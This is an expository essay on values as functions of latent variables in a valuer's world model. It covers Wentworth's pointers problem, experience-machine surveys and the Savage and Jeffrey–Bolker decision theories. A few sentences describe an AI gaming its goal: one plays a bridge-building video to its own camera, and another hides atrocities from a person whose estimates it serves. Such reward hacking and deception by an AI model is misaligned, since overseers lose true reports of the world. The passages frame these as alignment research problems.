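# Values as functions of latent variables in the valuer's world model

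## What does it mean to say that people value hidden variables?

Latent variables, also called hidden variables, are quantities that people can't observe directly but infer from what they do observe. For example, a doctor infers an infection from a thermometer reading. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argued that human values are mostly about latent variables. People care about friends, trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, all of which they have to infer from what they see and hear. Wentworth wrote the post for the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, but his claim is about people.

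### Ruth and Joan

Ruth lives in Leeds and wants her friend Joan, who has moved to Perth, to be happy. Ruth hears Joan's voice on the telephone once a fortnight and sees a few photographs. These are observables, variables whose values she receives directly. (Strictly, she infers even the voice from vibrations at her eardrum, but this doesn't affect the example.) She can't observe Joan's happiness directly, so she infers it using her world model, the picture she uses to predict what she will observe and what her actions will do. In this model, happy people nearly always sound cheerful on the telephone, but unhappy people sometimes do too.

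Suppose Ruth is 70% confident that Joan is happy. Suppose also that Joan sounds cheerful in 90% of calls when she is happy and in 50% when she is not. After a cheerful call, Ruth's confidence should rise to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.15), or about 81%. That figure is Ruth's estimate of the latent variable, Joan's happiness, which in this crude model has only two possible values, happy and not happy.

A utility function assigns a number to each way things could be, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. Suppose Ruth's utility is 10 if Joan is happy and 0 if she is not. After the call, Ruth expects a utility of 8.1, but the actual utility is 10 or 0, and she may never find out which. If Joan were miserable but a superb actress, Ruth's estimate of the probability that Joan is happy would climb towards 100%, while the actual utility would be 0. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) make the same point in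 *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* with the example of a person who wants their spouse to be happy, not just to look happy. That person's utility function takes the spouse's happiness, a latent variable, as its input. If the person only wanted the spouse to look happy, the input would be the person's own observations.

Minds posit such variables because some observations tend to occur together. Things with bark also tend to have leaves, wood and roots, and a child who asks why will probably hear "because they're trees". Wentworth and Lorell interpret "tree" in that answer as a latent variable that explains the correlations. Cognitive scientists describe the mind similarly. *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, a University of Basel course text, treats thinking about events, other people and oneself as inference from observations to their hidden causes.

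Observations do not always determine which hidden variables to posit. One person watching a loaded die can suppose that it has a fixed but unknown bias, while another can treat the rolls as a long series with complicated correlations and never mention a bias. Wentworth and Lorell point out that both will make identical predictions. So two agents could agree about everything they will ever observe and still disagree about what there is to care about. Wentworth and Lorell think that minds mostly settle on similar variables in practice, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

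### The formal model

Wentworth models a human as an idealized agent that holds probabilities, revises them by Bayes' rule (the calculation Ruth made after the call) and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The agent's world model is a causal diagram, a set of variables connected by arrows that run from causes to effects without forming loops. Each variable has a rule that gives its probabilities given the values of its direct causes. In Ruth's diagram, arrows run from trouble at Joan's work and from Ruth's letters to Joan's happiness, and from Joan's happiness to her tone of voice.

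The agent chooses the action a that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here X is the set of all variables in the diagram, observed and unobserved. The utility function u takes values of those variables and returns a number. E stands for expectation, so expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The introductory text *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* also gives this standard definition. The probabilities must come from the agent's own world model, because u takes that model's variables as its inputs.

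The remaining symbol, do(a), means that the agent sets its action to a, which removes any arrows in the diagram that normally lead into that action. This differs from learning that the action took place. Say Joan has trouble at work in 30% of months, and Ruth has so far written to her in 90% of the bad months and 10% of the others. In a bad month, Joan has a 50% chance of being happy with a letter and 30% without. In a good month, the chances are 95% and 80%. A letter helps in both cases. But in the record, Joan is happy in about 59% of the months with a letter and 78% of the months without one, because Ruth wrote mostly in the bad months. If Ruth's action is set instead, the chance of trouble is 30% whether or not she writes. Joan's chance of being happy is then about 82% with a letter and 65% without, so Ruth should write. Philosophers call choosing by this second pair of numbers causal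 decision theory.

So far this is a textbook agent. Wentworth then assumes that most of the variables in X are not observables, and claims that u depends mostly on the unobserved ones. Even atoms are latent variables, since no video of a tree determines where each of its atoms is, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited time. Gathering more data would therefore not turn Ruth's values into values about data. Some of what she cares about could be absent even when it appears to be present. For example, what looks like a smile might be a grimace.

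Unlike a person, the agent has a single consistent utility function and is cleanly separated from the world it acts on. Wentworth accepts that this defines the problem only within one particular model. The advantage is that any difficulty in the model can't be blamed on human inconsistency.

Describing choosers this way also has some formal support. Halpern and Piermont (2024) proved that if a person's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, one can derive from them a causal model, a probability distribution over the factors that the model leaves outside, and a utility function over outcomes. The theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms. It also requires a list of variables to be given in advance, because every intervention is an intervention on some variable. Wentworth's difficulty is about what the variables on that list stand for.

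### How a finite mind can value people it never thinks of

Ruth also cares a little about the happiness of people she will never meet. It would be strange to say that she cares only about those she has thought about. But a utility function that takes the happiness of billions of strangers as inputs seems too large for a human brain to hold.

The worry applies to any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), traditional theories of rational action treat the agent as separate from its environment and able to model that environment in every detail. A real agent has to fit its model of the world inside its own head, which is a small part of that world.

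Causal diagrams can take far less space than full probability tables. Three hundred yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a full table would need a probability for each. If no variable has more than three direct causes, a diagram needs at most eight numbers per variable, or 2,400 in all. Wentworth and Lorell go further and write the diagram as a computer program whose parts can call one another. Their example is the factorial, in which n! equals n times (n − 1)! and 0! equals 1. As a causal diagram, this rule repeats the same small piece endlessly, once for every n, but the program that generates it takes only a few lines. To calculate that 4! is 24, the computer creates only the five copies it needs, for 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

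Lazy evaluation is the programmer's term for computing a value only when something needs it. Ruth's knowledge of other people could work this way. She has a general idea of a household, with a few people in it who have moods and worries, and could fill in the details for any street in Lagos if a question about that street came up. Until then, the street's residents are in her world model only in the sense that the model implies them, and that is enough for her utility function to depend on them.

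Choosing is lazy as well. The agent never has to work out its total utility, because it only needs to know which option comes out higher. Suppose Ruth's utility is a sum with one term for each person:

u(X) = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

Each Xᵢ is the happiness of person i, and each fᵢ turns that happiness into an amount of utility for Ruth. Joan is person 3, and a letter to Joan affects X₃ and nobody else. Then

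E[u(X) | do(letter)] − E[u(X) | do(no letter)] = E[f₃(X₃) | do(letter)] − E[f₃(X₃) | do(no letter)]

Every other term has the same expected value whether Ruth writes or not, so those terms cancel in the subtraction. If a happy Joan is worth 10 points, the right-hand side is 8.15 − 6.5 = 1.65 in favour of writing. Ruth gets the same answer from these two numbers as she would from the full sum over billions of people, and on this account she never evaluates her utility function.

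The trick works this cleanly because the terms are separate. If Joan's happiness counted for more with Ruth when Joan's daughter was happy too, a single f would have to take both as inputs, and Ruth would have to think about the daughter. The trick also relies on most actions having no predictable effect on most of the world. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of choosing between a lamb karahi and a burrito for lunch. The choice makes no difference to a father's collection of old milk bottles, so nobody needs to think about the bottles when ordering. They expect such differences to fade quickly as they spread through the model. That seems right for lunch, but less obviously right for a decision about a new power station. They say it is still an open problem how an agent could keep its beliefs up to date in a model this large.

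### The pointers problem

Ruth seems to want the actual world to be a certain way, whatever she believes about it. Yet the inputs to her utility function seem to be high-level items in her world model, such as friends and their moods, and some items in a world model may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If values concern the actual world, it is awkward that their inputs might not be in it.

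The true inputs are neither complete physical states of the universe, down to the last particle, nor Ruth's estimates. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and Ruth cares about molecules only insofar as they make up things like Joan. If the inputs were her estimates, a skilful enough deception would give her everything she wants, and an AI that served her estimates could do well by hiding atrocities from her.

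Wentworth compares the problem to a type error in programming, which occurs when a function receives a kind of input it cannot accept, such as a word given to a square root function. Ruth's function u takes the variables in her model as inputs. The world outside her head isn't divided into those variables, so strictly speaking it can't be an input to u. We need a translation between the world and her model's variables before we can ask whether her values are actually satisfied, rather than satisfied as far as she can tell.

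The pointers problem is to work out which functions of which variables in the environment, or in some other world model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's world model, and what "correspond" means. In programming, a pointer is a stored address that leads to data held elsewhere. To Ruth, Joan's happiness feels like a fact about Joan, in Perth, that Ruth could learn more about, rather than a variable in a model. In that sense the variable points to something, and the thing it points to, if there is one, is its referent.

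The phrase "functions of variables" matters because a good translation need not match items one to one. The temperature of a gas, for example, corresponds to an average over the motions of all its molecules rather than to any single molecule. A physicist whose model contained only molecules could still compute it.

Wentworth separates the question of whether a latent variable corresponds to anything from the question of what it corresponds to. Some variables don't correspond to anything. People have a clear concept of a perpetual motion machine, for example, but almost certainly no such machine exists. Other variables do seem to correspond to something. The word "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern too and realize that examining one tree tells it something about the next. Wentworth treats this predictive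 usefulness as a sign that the concept corresponds to something real, but it doesn't provide a rule for saying exactly what the concept refers to.

Observables don't have this problem, because the agent's wiring fixes what they correspond to. Wentworth and Lorell imagine an agent that believes it lives in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulated grid world, and wants there to be many gliders, which are small patterns that move across the grid. Someone then connects its input to a light sensor in an office and its output to a motor. Its input variable now tracks the light in the office, whatever the agent believes about it, but its glider variables track nothing. The agent will predict badly and achieve nothing of interest, but it violates no rule of probability or decision theory.

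An AI meant to help Ruth will inherit her mistakes if it plans with her world model, but a better model may lack the variables that her utility function depends on. Wentworth judged in 2020 that this problem was the main conceptual barrier to alignment. The judgement concerns what it could mean for an AI to learn human values, a question that comes before how to train one.

### Diamonds, bridges and the name

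Researchers had earlier encountered a related problem called ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a world model treats as existing. A tutorial on *ontology identification* defines the problem as giving an advanced agent a goal when its representation of the world is likely to change in ways its makers did not foresee. The standard example is an AI told to make as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose diamond because, unlike happiness, it has a crisp definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that, even with this definition, the programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or how to find diamonds in whatever internal representation the AI builds. Suppose they know about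 atoms but not about nuclei, and write a goal that counts carbon atoms as basic objects. The AI then discovers nuclear physics. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on making diamonds. Arbital reported that nobody had even a candidate formula that would make an AI do this.

Wentworth took the word "pointers" from Abram Demski's posts about how to point an AI at what people want, though he admitted some doubt about whether they were describing the same thing. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) considers an AI that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If the AI learns to recognize success from camera images, it can succeed by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Demski considered a different design, in which the AI first learns a world model only to predict well, and then learns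 a test for bridge-building that it applies to the state of the model instead of the image. A video should now fail the test, because the model contains a screen and no bridge. The goal in this design depends on latent variables instead of observables, as human values do in Wentworth's later account, but Demski thought the way it learned the test still had serious faults.

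## Do people value anything beyond their own experience?

Wentworth assumed that Ruth wants Joan to be happy, not just to hear a cheerful voice on the telephone. Someone could object that Ruth really wants the warm feeling she gets from believing Joan is happy. If all wants were like that, people would care only about their own experiences, and the friends and forests in their world models would matter only as a way of getting pleasant ones.

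Philosophers have mostly argued about this in connection with hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. The best-known argument against hedonism is Nozick's "The Experience Machine", a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

### The machine

Nozick imagined a machine that can give people any experience they want. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and feels as if they are really writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years, the user comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. In a 1989 version, Nozick removed the breaks and made the choice cover the rest of the user's life. For Ruth, the machine could supply a fortnightly call from a delighted Joan, whatever was really happening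 in Perth.

Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thought there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. And many people want to stay open to a reality deeper than anything humans could build, but the machine would confine them to a man-made one.

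Nozick then imagined two more machines that might supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would first turn users into whatever sort of person they would like to be, but it would be odd to become brave and kind and then enter the experience machine. A result machine would produce in the world whatever results the user would have produced. Something still seems to be missing, and Nozick guessed that people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

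The argument against hedonism can take the following form. Its first two steps follow a version in slides by Weijers and Nicholls (2018).

1. When asked to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to a life in the machine.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of why reality matters to so many people for its own sake is that contact with it is good for people in itself.
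4. If anything besides experience is good for people in itself, then hedonism is false, and so is every other theory on which only experience counts.
5. So all those theories are false.

Steps 2 and 3 are inferences to the best explanation, so a better explanation would undermine either one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* contrasts this form of the argument with a cruder one that goes straight from what most people value to what is valuable. The cruder form is invalid. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't value it is mistaken.

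### A happy life built on lies

Nozick's 1989 discussion includes a case that doesn't involve an experience machine. Few parents would want their children to have a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions the children would never detect. In this life, critics and friends praise the child's work but snicker at it in private, the apparently faithful spouse has secret affairs, and the grandchildren only pretend to be affectionate. Shelly Kagan gave a similar example in 1994, in which a successful businessman dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him, when they were all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than the life of a man who had exactly the same experiences but was really loved and respected.

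This case avoids some of the machine's difficulties because it involves no strange technology and nobody has to give up their present life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have objected that, in comparisons of this sort, the real life may seem better only because it does more good for the world. That is a fair objection to comparing a real scientist with one in a tank. It is a weaker objection to the businessman's case, since he could do as much for his customers in either life, although disgust at the people around him might influence our judgement instead.

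### Do people refuse because they distrust the machine?

Hedonists have looked for other explanations of why people refuse to plug in. One is that people doubt the machine would work. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave students in four first-year marketing and philosophy classes one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) refused to plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction.

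Without that third, there would still be about 44 refusals against 13 acceptances, so distrust can't be the whole explanation. It may explain more than the written answers suggest, because people don't always know why they chose as they did. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people much in imagining the case as described. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case, compared with 39% of the laypeople who chose reality.

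### Do people just prefer the life they have?

Status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, is a more serious rival explanation. Nearly everyone who reads Nozick's question believes they already live in the real world, so refusing the machine also means keeping things as they are. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed asking people instead whether they would leave a machine they were already in.

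In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had come from an experience machine, because of a mix-up. They could stay in the machine or return to real life. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 87% chose to stay when told that they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, 50% when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 46% when given no details about their real life.

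De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have been living, whether or not it is real, but the evidence for this is thin. Each group had only 24 students, as Weijers (2018) noted in *Experience Machine Experiments*, and none of them answered Nozick's original question, so the comparison depends on answers from other researchers' students. Basil Smith pointed out that leaving the machine would also mean losing every existing relationship, and a person can mind that without being biased.

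One result also seems hard for hedonists to explain. About 13 of the 24 students chose to leave the machine for a real life they knew nothing about. Students who cared only about pleasure and were biased towards the status quo should hardly ever have done so, though some may have hoped that real life would be more fun. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) now mentions risk aversion as well as status quo bias as a possible influence on the refusals, but a dislike of risk should also have kept these students in the machine.

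Weijers tried to balance the status quo instead of reversing it. In the most carefully balanced scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and won't remember choosing. About 55% of 77 students said that the machine would be best for Boris, whereas 16% had chosen it for themselves in Nozick's version. Weijers's later slides attribute about 16 percentage points of the rise to removing irrelevant worries, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to balancing the status quo, which suggests that the status quo mattered in these surveys but wasn't the largest influence.

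Boris's two futures also differ greatly in how pleasant they are. Rowland (2017) argued in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that a person can value reality for its own sake and still think that enough extra pleasure is worth losing it for. De Brigard's figures fit this view, since many more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. Weijers concluded only that the Boris case gives no strong evidence for or against theories that only experience matters.

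Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 chose reality for him. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or still believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because it didn't offer the answer "the two lives are equally good", which is what a convinced hedonist should say. Critics also raise what they call the freebie problem. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still pick the real life, because Boris loses nothing by it and it might be better. But Rowland had asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. People who were merely hedging would probably not have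 written that. The study is decent evidence that people care about reality to some degree, but it can't show how much, because they didn't have to give anything up to choose it.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% of their participants would accept an experience machine, while 53% would take a daily pill that made their experiences almost entirely pleasant. Nozick would expect this difference, because a person on the pill still has real friends and does real things. But pills are also more familiar than experience machines, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

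Weijers found that 42% of 140 Americans thought they should accept a place in an experience machine. In a second group of 101, who read that their family and friends had already plugged into their own machines and were out of reach, the figure was 68%. A hedonist would predict this increase, because a real life without friends or family would be much less pleasant. The increase therefore doesn't show that people care about particular friends more than about reality in general, though that explanation would fit Ruth's case.

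### Is caring about reality a roundabout way of seeking pleasure?

A hedonist can also accept that people want real friends and real achievements, and use pleasure to explain why they want them. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. On this view, people come to care about reality because doing so has generally brought them pleasure, and the fact that they refuse to enter the experience machine is not evidence that anything but pleasure is good for them.

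Silverstein may be right about where such desires come from, and Ruth may have grown fond of Joan because Joan was good company. But that doesn't show that her concern for Joan is now a desire for Ruth's own pleasure. If Ruth would turn down a machine that offered her more pleasure, she wants something else, whatever first produced the desire. A hedonist who disagrees would have to claim that Ruth is unconsciously seeking pleasure even when she knowingly chooses less of it, and that claim needs its own evidence.

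A weaker version is more plausible. The thought of climbing into a tank is upsetting, and people often avoid a short unpleasantness, such as a trip to the dentist, even when enduring it would benefit them later. Nozick told readers to ignore the distress of plugging in, but some of them probably couldn't. This might explain some refusals of the machine, but it doesn't explain the verdict on the businessman, because that case doesn't involve plugging in.

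Nozick answered the suggestion that people want the comforting feeling of being in touch with reality by saying that the experience machine could provide that feeling too. The deceived businessman also had this feeling all his life. Nozick wrote that the deceived person in his own example wants the love and admiration to be real, and takes pleasure in them because they seem to be.

In a 2021 survey, K. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant bliss but no virtual world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future to aim for. The result bears more on hedonism than on whether people value anything beyond their own experience, because someone who cared only about having rich and varied experiences would also reject this future.

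### Three conclusions and how far the cases support them

Philosophers have drawn several conclusions from these cases, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- People have preferences about more than their own experience.
- The other things that they prefer are good for them.
- The objects of these preferences are latent variables in people's own world models.

The cases give good support to the claim that people have preferences about more than experience. The claim requires only that many people care which of two lives is real when both feel the same. The share who choose the machine ranges from 10% to 87% depending on the story, and most of the stories mix this preference with large differences in pleasure or with the loss of a familiar life, so none of these surveys measures how strong the preference is. Ordinary behaviour also supports the claim. A parent who takes out life insurance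 wants the children to have money at a time when the parent will experience nothing. Few parents would accept a worthless policy at half the price, even with a drug that made them forget it was worthless, so a hedonist's explanation that they are buying peace of mind seems inadequate.

We need another premise to show that these things are good for the people who want them. People can want things that do them no good, and evolution or upbringing might make them care about the truth whether or not it benefits them. Some philosophers supply the premise that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires come true. But then the minority who want to plug in would be better off in the tank, which most people find hard to accept. Nozick rejected this premise. He thought that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important.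 Wentworth's account doesn't need to settle the dispute, because it concerns what people value, not what benefits them. Much of what Ruth values, for example, benefits Joan rather than Ruth, if it benefits anyone.

The claim about latent variables needs a different addition, about how minds work: people can prefer one possibility to another only if they can represent the difference, and they represent what they can't observe with variables that they infer. The businessman inferred his wife's love from what she said and did, and people learn about their own courage in much the same way, from how they behave when they are frightened. This addition has to rest on evidence from psychology, because the thought experiment doesn't establish it. The thought experiment shows only that the businessman wanted something other than a series of experiences, since he had all the experiences and still didn't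 get what he wanted. Nozick wrote as if the object of the businessman's desire were simply a fact about the world.

Even with the claim added, Nozick's reasons don't all fit equally well. Wanting to write a novel or to be brave is easy to describe in terms of latent variables. Wanting to stay open to a reality deeper than anything humans could build is harder, because a person can want this with no idea of what such a reality would contain. Perhaps the person's world model has a variable for that reality but doesn't specify its contents. Nozick also thought that we value the connection to reality, not just true beliefs about it. If Ruth values that connection, her utility depends both on Joan's happiness and on whether her belief about it responds to how Joan really is. Her world model would then need variables for her own beliefs as well as for Joan.

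The word "object" is also ambiguous. The businessman's world model contained a variable for his wife's love, and he was almost certain it had the value he wanted, but she didn't love him. So a latent variable can be the object of his preference only if its actual value can differ from his estimate of it, and the thought experiment doesn't show what determines the actual value.

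## What is a utility function a function of?

In Wentworth's model, Ruth's utility function takes as input the values of all the variables in her world model. Decision theorists have two older answers. Leonard Savage assigned utilities to the consequences of acts, while Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker assigned them to propositions, which are claims a person can suppose to be true. The two answers differ in how much of the world Ruth has to describe before she can assign utility to any of it.

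### Savage's acts and consequences

Savage (1972) explained his theory with the example of a cook making an omelette in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away.

Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. This example has two states, one in which the egg is good and one in which it is rotten. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, such as getting a six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash. Savage allowed consequences to involve the well-being of others, so Joan's happiness qualifies. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Breaking the egg straight into the bowl assigns a six-egg omelette to the state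 in which the egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs to the state in which it is rotten.

Utility attaches to the consequences, and the value of an act f is

U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states, P gives their probabilities, and u gives the utility of the consequence that f has in each state. Savage started from preferences among acts and didn't assume that people have P and u in their heads. He laid down seven postulates about these preferences. The first is that they form a consistent ranking. The second comes from his "sure-thing principle". For example, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win, should buy it without knowing who will win. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the postulates ranks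 acts as if by calculating U. The preferences determine P uniquely, and they determine u except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

Ruth's decision about writing to Joan fits this scheme if we redefine the states. Savage's states describe matters outside the person's control, so "Joan is happy" can't be a state if a letter might cheer her up. Ruth can instead use the states "happy whether or not I write", "happy only if I write" and "unhappy either way". If a letter never makes Joan unhappy, the earlier figures give these states probabilities of 65%, 16.5% and 18.5%. Writing is then worth 8.15 and not writing 6.5, as in the causal diagram.

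Savage's theorem requires preferences over every function from states to consequences, even acts that no one could perform. The omelette problem has two states and six different consequences, which makes 36 functions, and the cook can perform only three of them. One of the others produces a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and wastes five good eggs if it is fine. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the more dramatic example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

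Savage needed the extra functions because he used them to measure beliefs and values. To find out which of two events Ruth thinks more probable, he would see which she prefers: an act that brings a good consequence if the first event happens, or one that brings the same consequence if the second happens. To compare two consequences, he used constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. If one of Ruth's consequences is that Joan enjoys a long retirement, Ruth must have an attitude toward an act that brings this about even in states where Joan dies young.

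*A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) weakens Savage's assumption about constant acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, two constant acts are enough for essentially Savage's result, and a similar result is possible without the full set of functions if the objects of preference have some extra structure. So the absurd acts are mostly a product of Savage's method of proof, and someone who attaches utility to consequences can avoid many of them.

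### Small worlds

A harder question is what counts as a consequence. Savage imagined a person who is going on a picnic and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. If owning the bathing suit were a consequence, its value would depend on whether the picnic was near water. But Savage's third postulate requires a consequence to keep the same rank in every state. He replied that the real consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends.

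But the value of a swim can depend on other things, such as whether the swimmer catches pneumonia. If we keep adding whatever matters, each consequence describes a whole life, and the person has only one decision to make, which is how to live. Savage accepted this as an idealization but called it "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand, since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way.

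People instead reason about what Savage called small worlds. In his example, Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. Jones treats these as three definite consequences, although the convertible will be worth much more to him if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. In the "grand world", which includes everything that matters to Jones, owning the convertible is an act with uncertain consequences. Each state of the small world is a set of grand-world states.

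Savage worked out when a small world yields the same results as the grand one. If the small world satisfies his postulates, its utilities automatically match the grand world's, but its probabilities may not. Suppose Ruth can choose one of two raffle tickets, each with a bicycle for Joan as the prize. One ticket wins if Perth has a wet spring, and the other if the spring is dry. Ruth thinks the two equally likely, but a bicycle for Joan is worth 2 points to her in a wet spring and 8 in a dry one. The wet ticket is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the dry ticket 0.5 × 8 = 4.

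If we treat "Joan gets a bicycle" as a consequence with a single utility, that utility has to be the average, 5. The tickets can then be worth 1 and 4 only if a wet spring has a 20% chance and a dry one 80%. An observer who used this small world would predict Ruth's choice of ticket correctly but be wrong about what weather she expects.

Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled like this in practice, but he couldn't find a usable test for it. He also doubted that anyone could state complete rules for choosing a small world, and left the choice to judgement and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complained that modern Bayesians nevertheless treat Savage's theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

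"Joan is happy" is also a small-world consequence. Ruth gave it 10 points, but she would probably give it fewer if she learned that Joan's happiness came from joining a cult. The 10 is an average over ways of being happy that Ruth hasn't listed.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

Jeffrey's 1965 theory treats every value as an average of this kind. Bolker supplied the main mathematical proof. Fishburn, in a survey of expected utility theories, called Jeffrey and Bolker's theory "mono-set" because it assigns utilities and probabilities to the same things. These are propositions, such as "Joan is happy", "it will rain in Perth" and "I will write to Joan". They form an algebra, which means that the collection also contains the negation of any proposition in it and the result of joining any two with "and" or "or".

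Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability, des, which measures how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. If A and B can't both be true,

des(A or B) = [P(A)des(A) + P(B)des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose Joan will visit Leeds at most once this year. Ruth gives a summer visit a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of 10, and a winter visit a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 4. The desirability of "Joan visits" is then (6 + 0.8) / 0.8 = 8.5. This is closer to 10 than to 4 because a summer visit is three times as likely.

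Ruth can divide up the possibilities differently and get the same result. Suppose Joan is as likely as not to bring her daughter, whatever the season, and Ruth's desirabilities are 12 for a summer visit with the daughter, 8 for a summer visit without her, 6 for winter with her and 2 for winter without. These average to 10 for summer and 4 for winter, as before. If Ruth divides the visits by company instead of season, a visit with the daughter has a desirability of 10.5 and a visit without her 6.5. Each has a probability of 0.4, so the average is again 8.5. Decision theorists call this property partition invariance. It holds for an agent whose desirabilities fit the averaging rule perfectly, but a person in a hurry may still get different answers from different ways of dividing the question.

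Acts are propositions too, so Ruth never has to rank an act she considers impossible. Bolker thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they feel cannot happen. Ruth can also assign a probability to her own future choice, which she cannot do in Savage's scheme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi objected that such probabilities make no sense, while Joyce and Rabinowicz argued that they are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

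Desirability differs from the causal calculation Ruth made about her letter. Because she has written mostly in Joan's bad months, "I write" is bad news, with a desirability of about 5.9, compared with 7.8 for "I don't write". Someone who always chose the act with the highest desirability would not write to Joan, at least until they found out what sort of month it was. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that the framework doesn't require anyone to choose this way. A causal decision theorist can keep the algebra and use a different probability calculation for acts.

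Preferences also determine less in this theory than in Savage's. Suppose the only alternative to a visit is that Joan stays in Perth all year, with a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 0. If we change the probabilities of the summer visit, the winter visit and the year in Perth to 0.70, 0.17 and 0.13, and their desirabilities to about 8.6, 4.7 and 0, Ruth still ranks the three possibilities, and all the "or" combinations of them, in the same order. We get the new numbers by multiplying each probability by a factor that rises with desirability, and dividing the desirability by the same factor. So we can't tell from Ruth's preferences alone whether she thinks a summer visit is 60% likely or 70% likely.

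Her probabilities become unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit, or if she also judges directly which propositions are more probable. Savage got uniqueness without either condition, but he had to assume that a consequence is worth the same in every state. As the raffle shows, that assumption can lead to unique probabilities that are wrong.

Bolker's proof assumes that any proposition, however detailed, can be divided into more specific ones, and no finite mind could represent them all. Fishburn lists a finite version by Domotor, so this assumption may again be a feature of the proof more than of the idea.

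### Does Ruth need complete worlds?

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) used Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to argue against a view he called reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, its utility function assigns a number to each configuration, and a computer program could calculate that number to any precision. Ruth's utility function would then take particles as inputs, and would have to include a happiness detector to work out Joan's mood from them.

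Demski proposed starting from what the agent can think about. Ruth infers tables, quarks and moods from what she sees and hears, so they can all appear in her propositions in the same way. She only has to evaluate the propositions that come up and keep her evaluations consistent. Her algebra of propositions doesn't need to contain a complete world, which would be a proposition specific enough to settle every other question.

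His argument about computation involves an agent that gets 10 points if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. Suppose a program tries to work out the agent's utility by reading the complete history of a world, one day at a time. If it reaches a day when the agent presses the button, it can stop and print 10. If the agent never presses the button, the program has to read forever, because no finite number of days can rule out a later press. So no program can calculate this utility function from complete histories.

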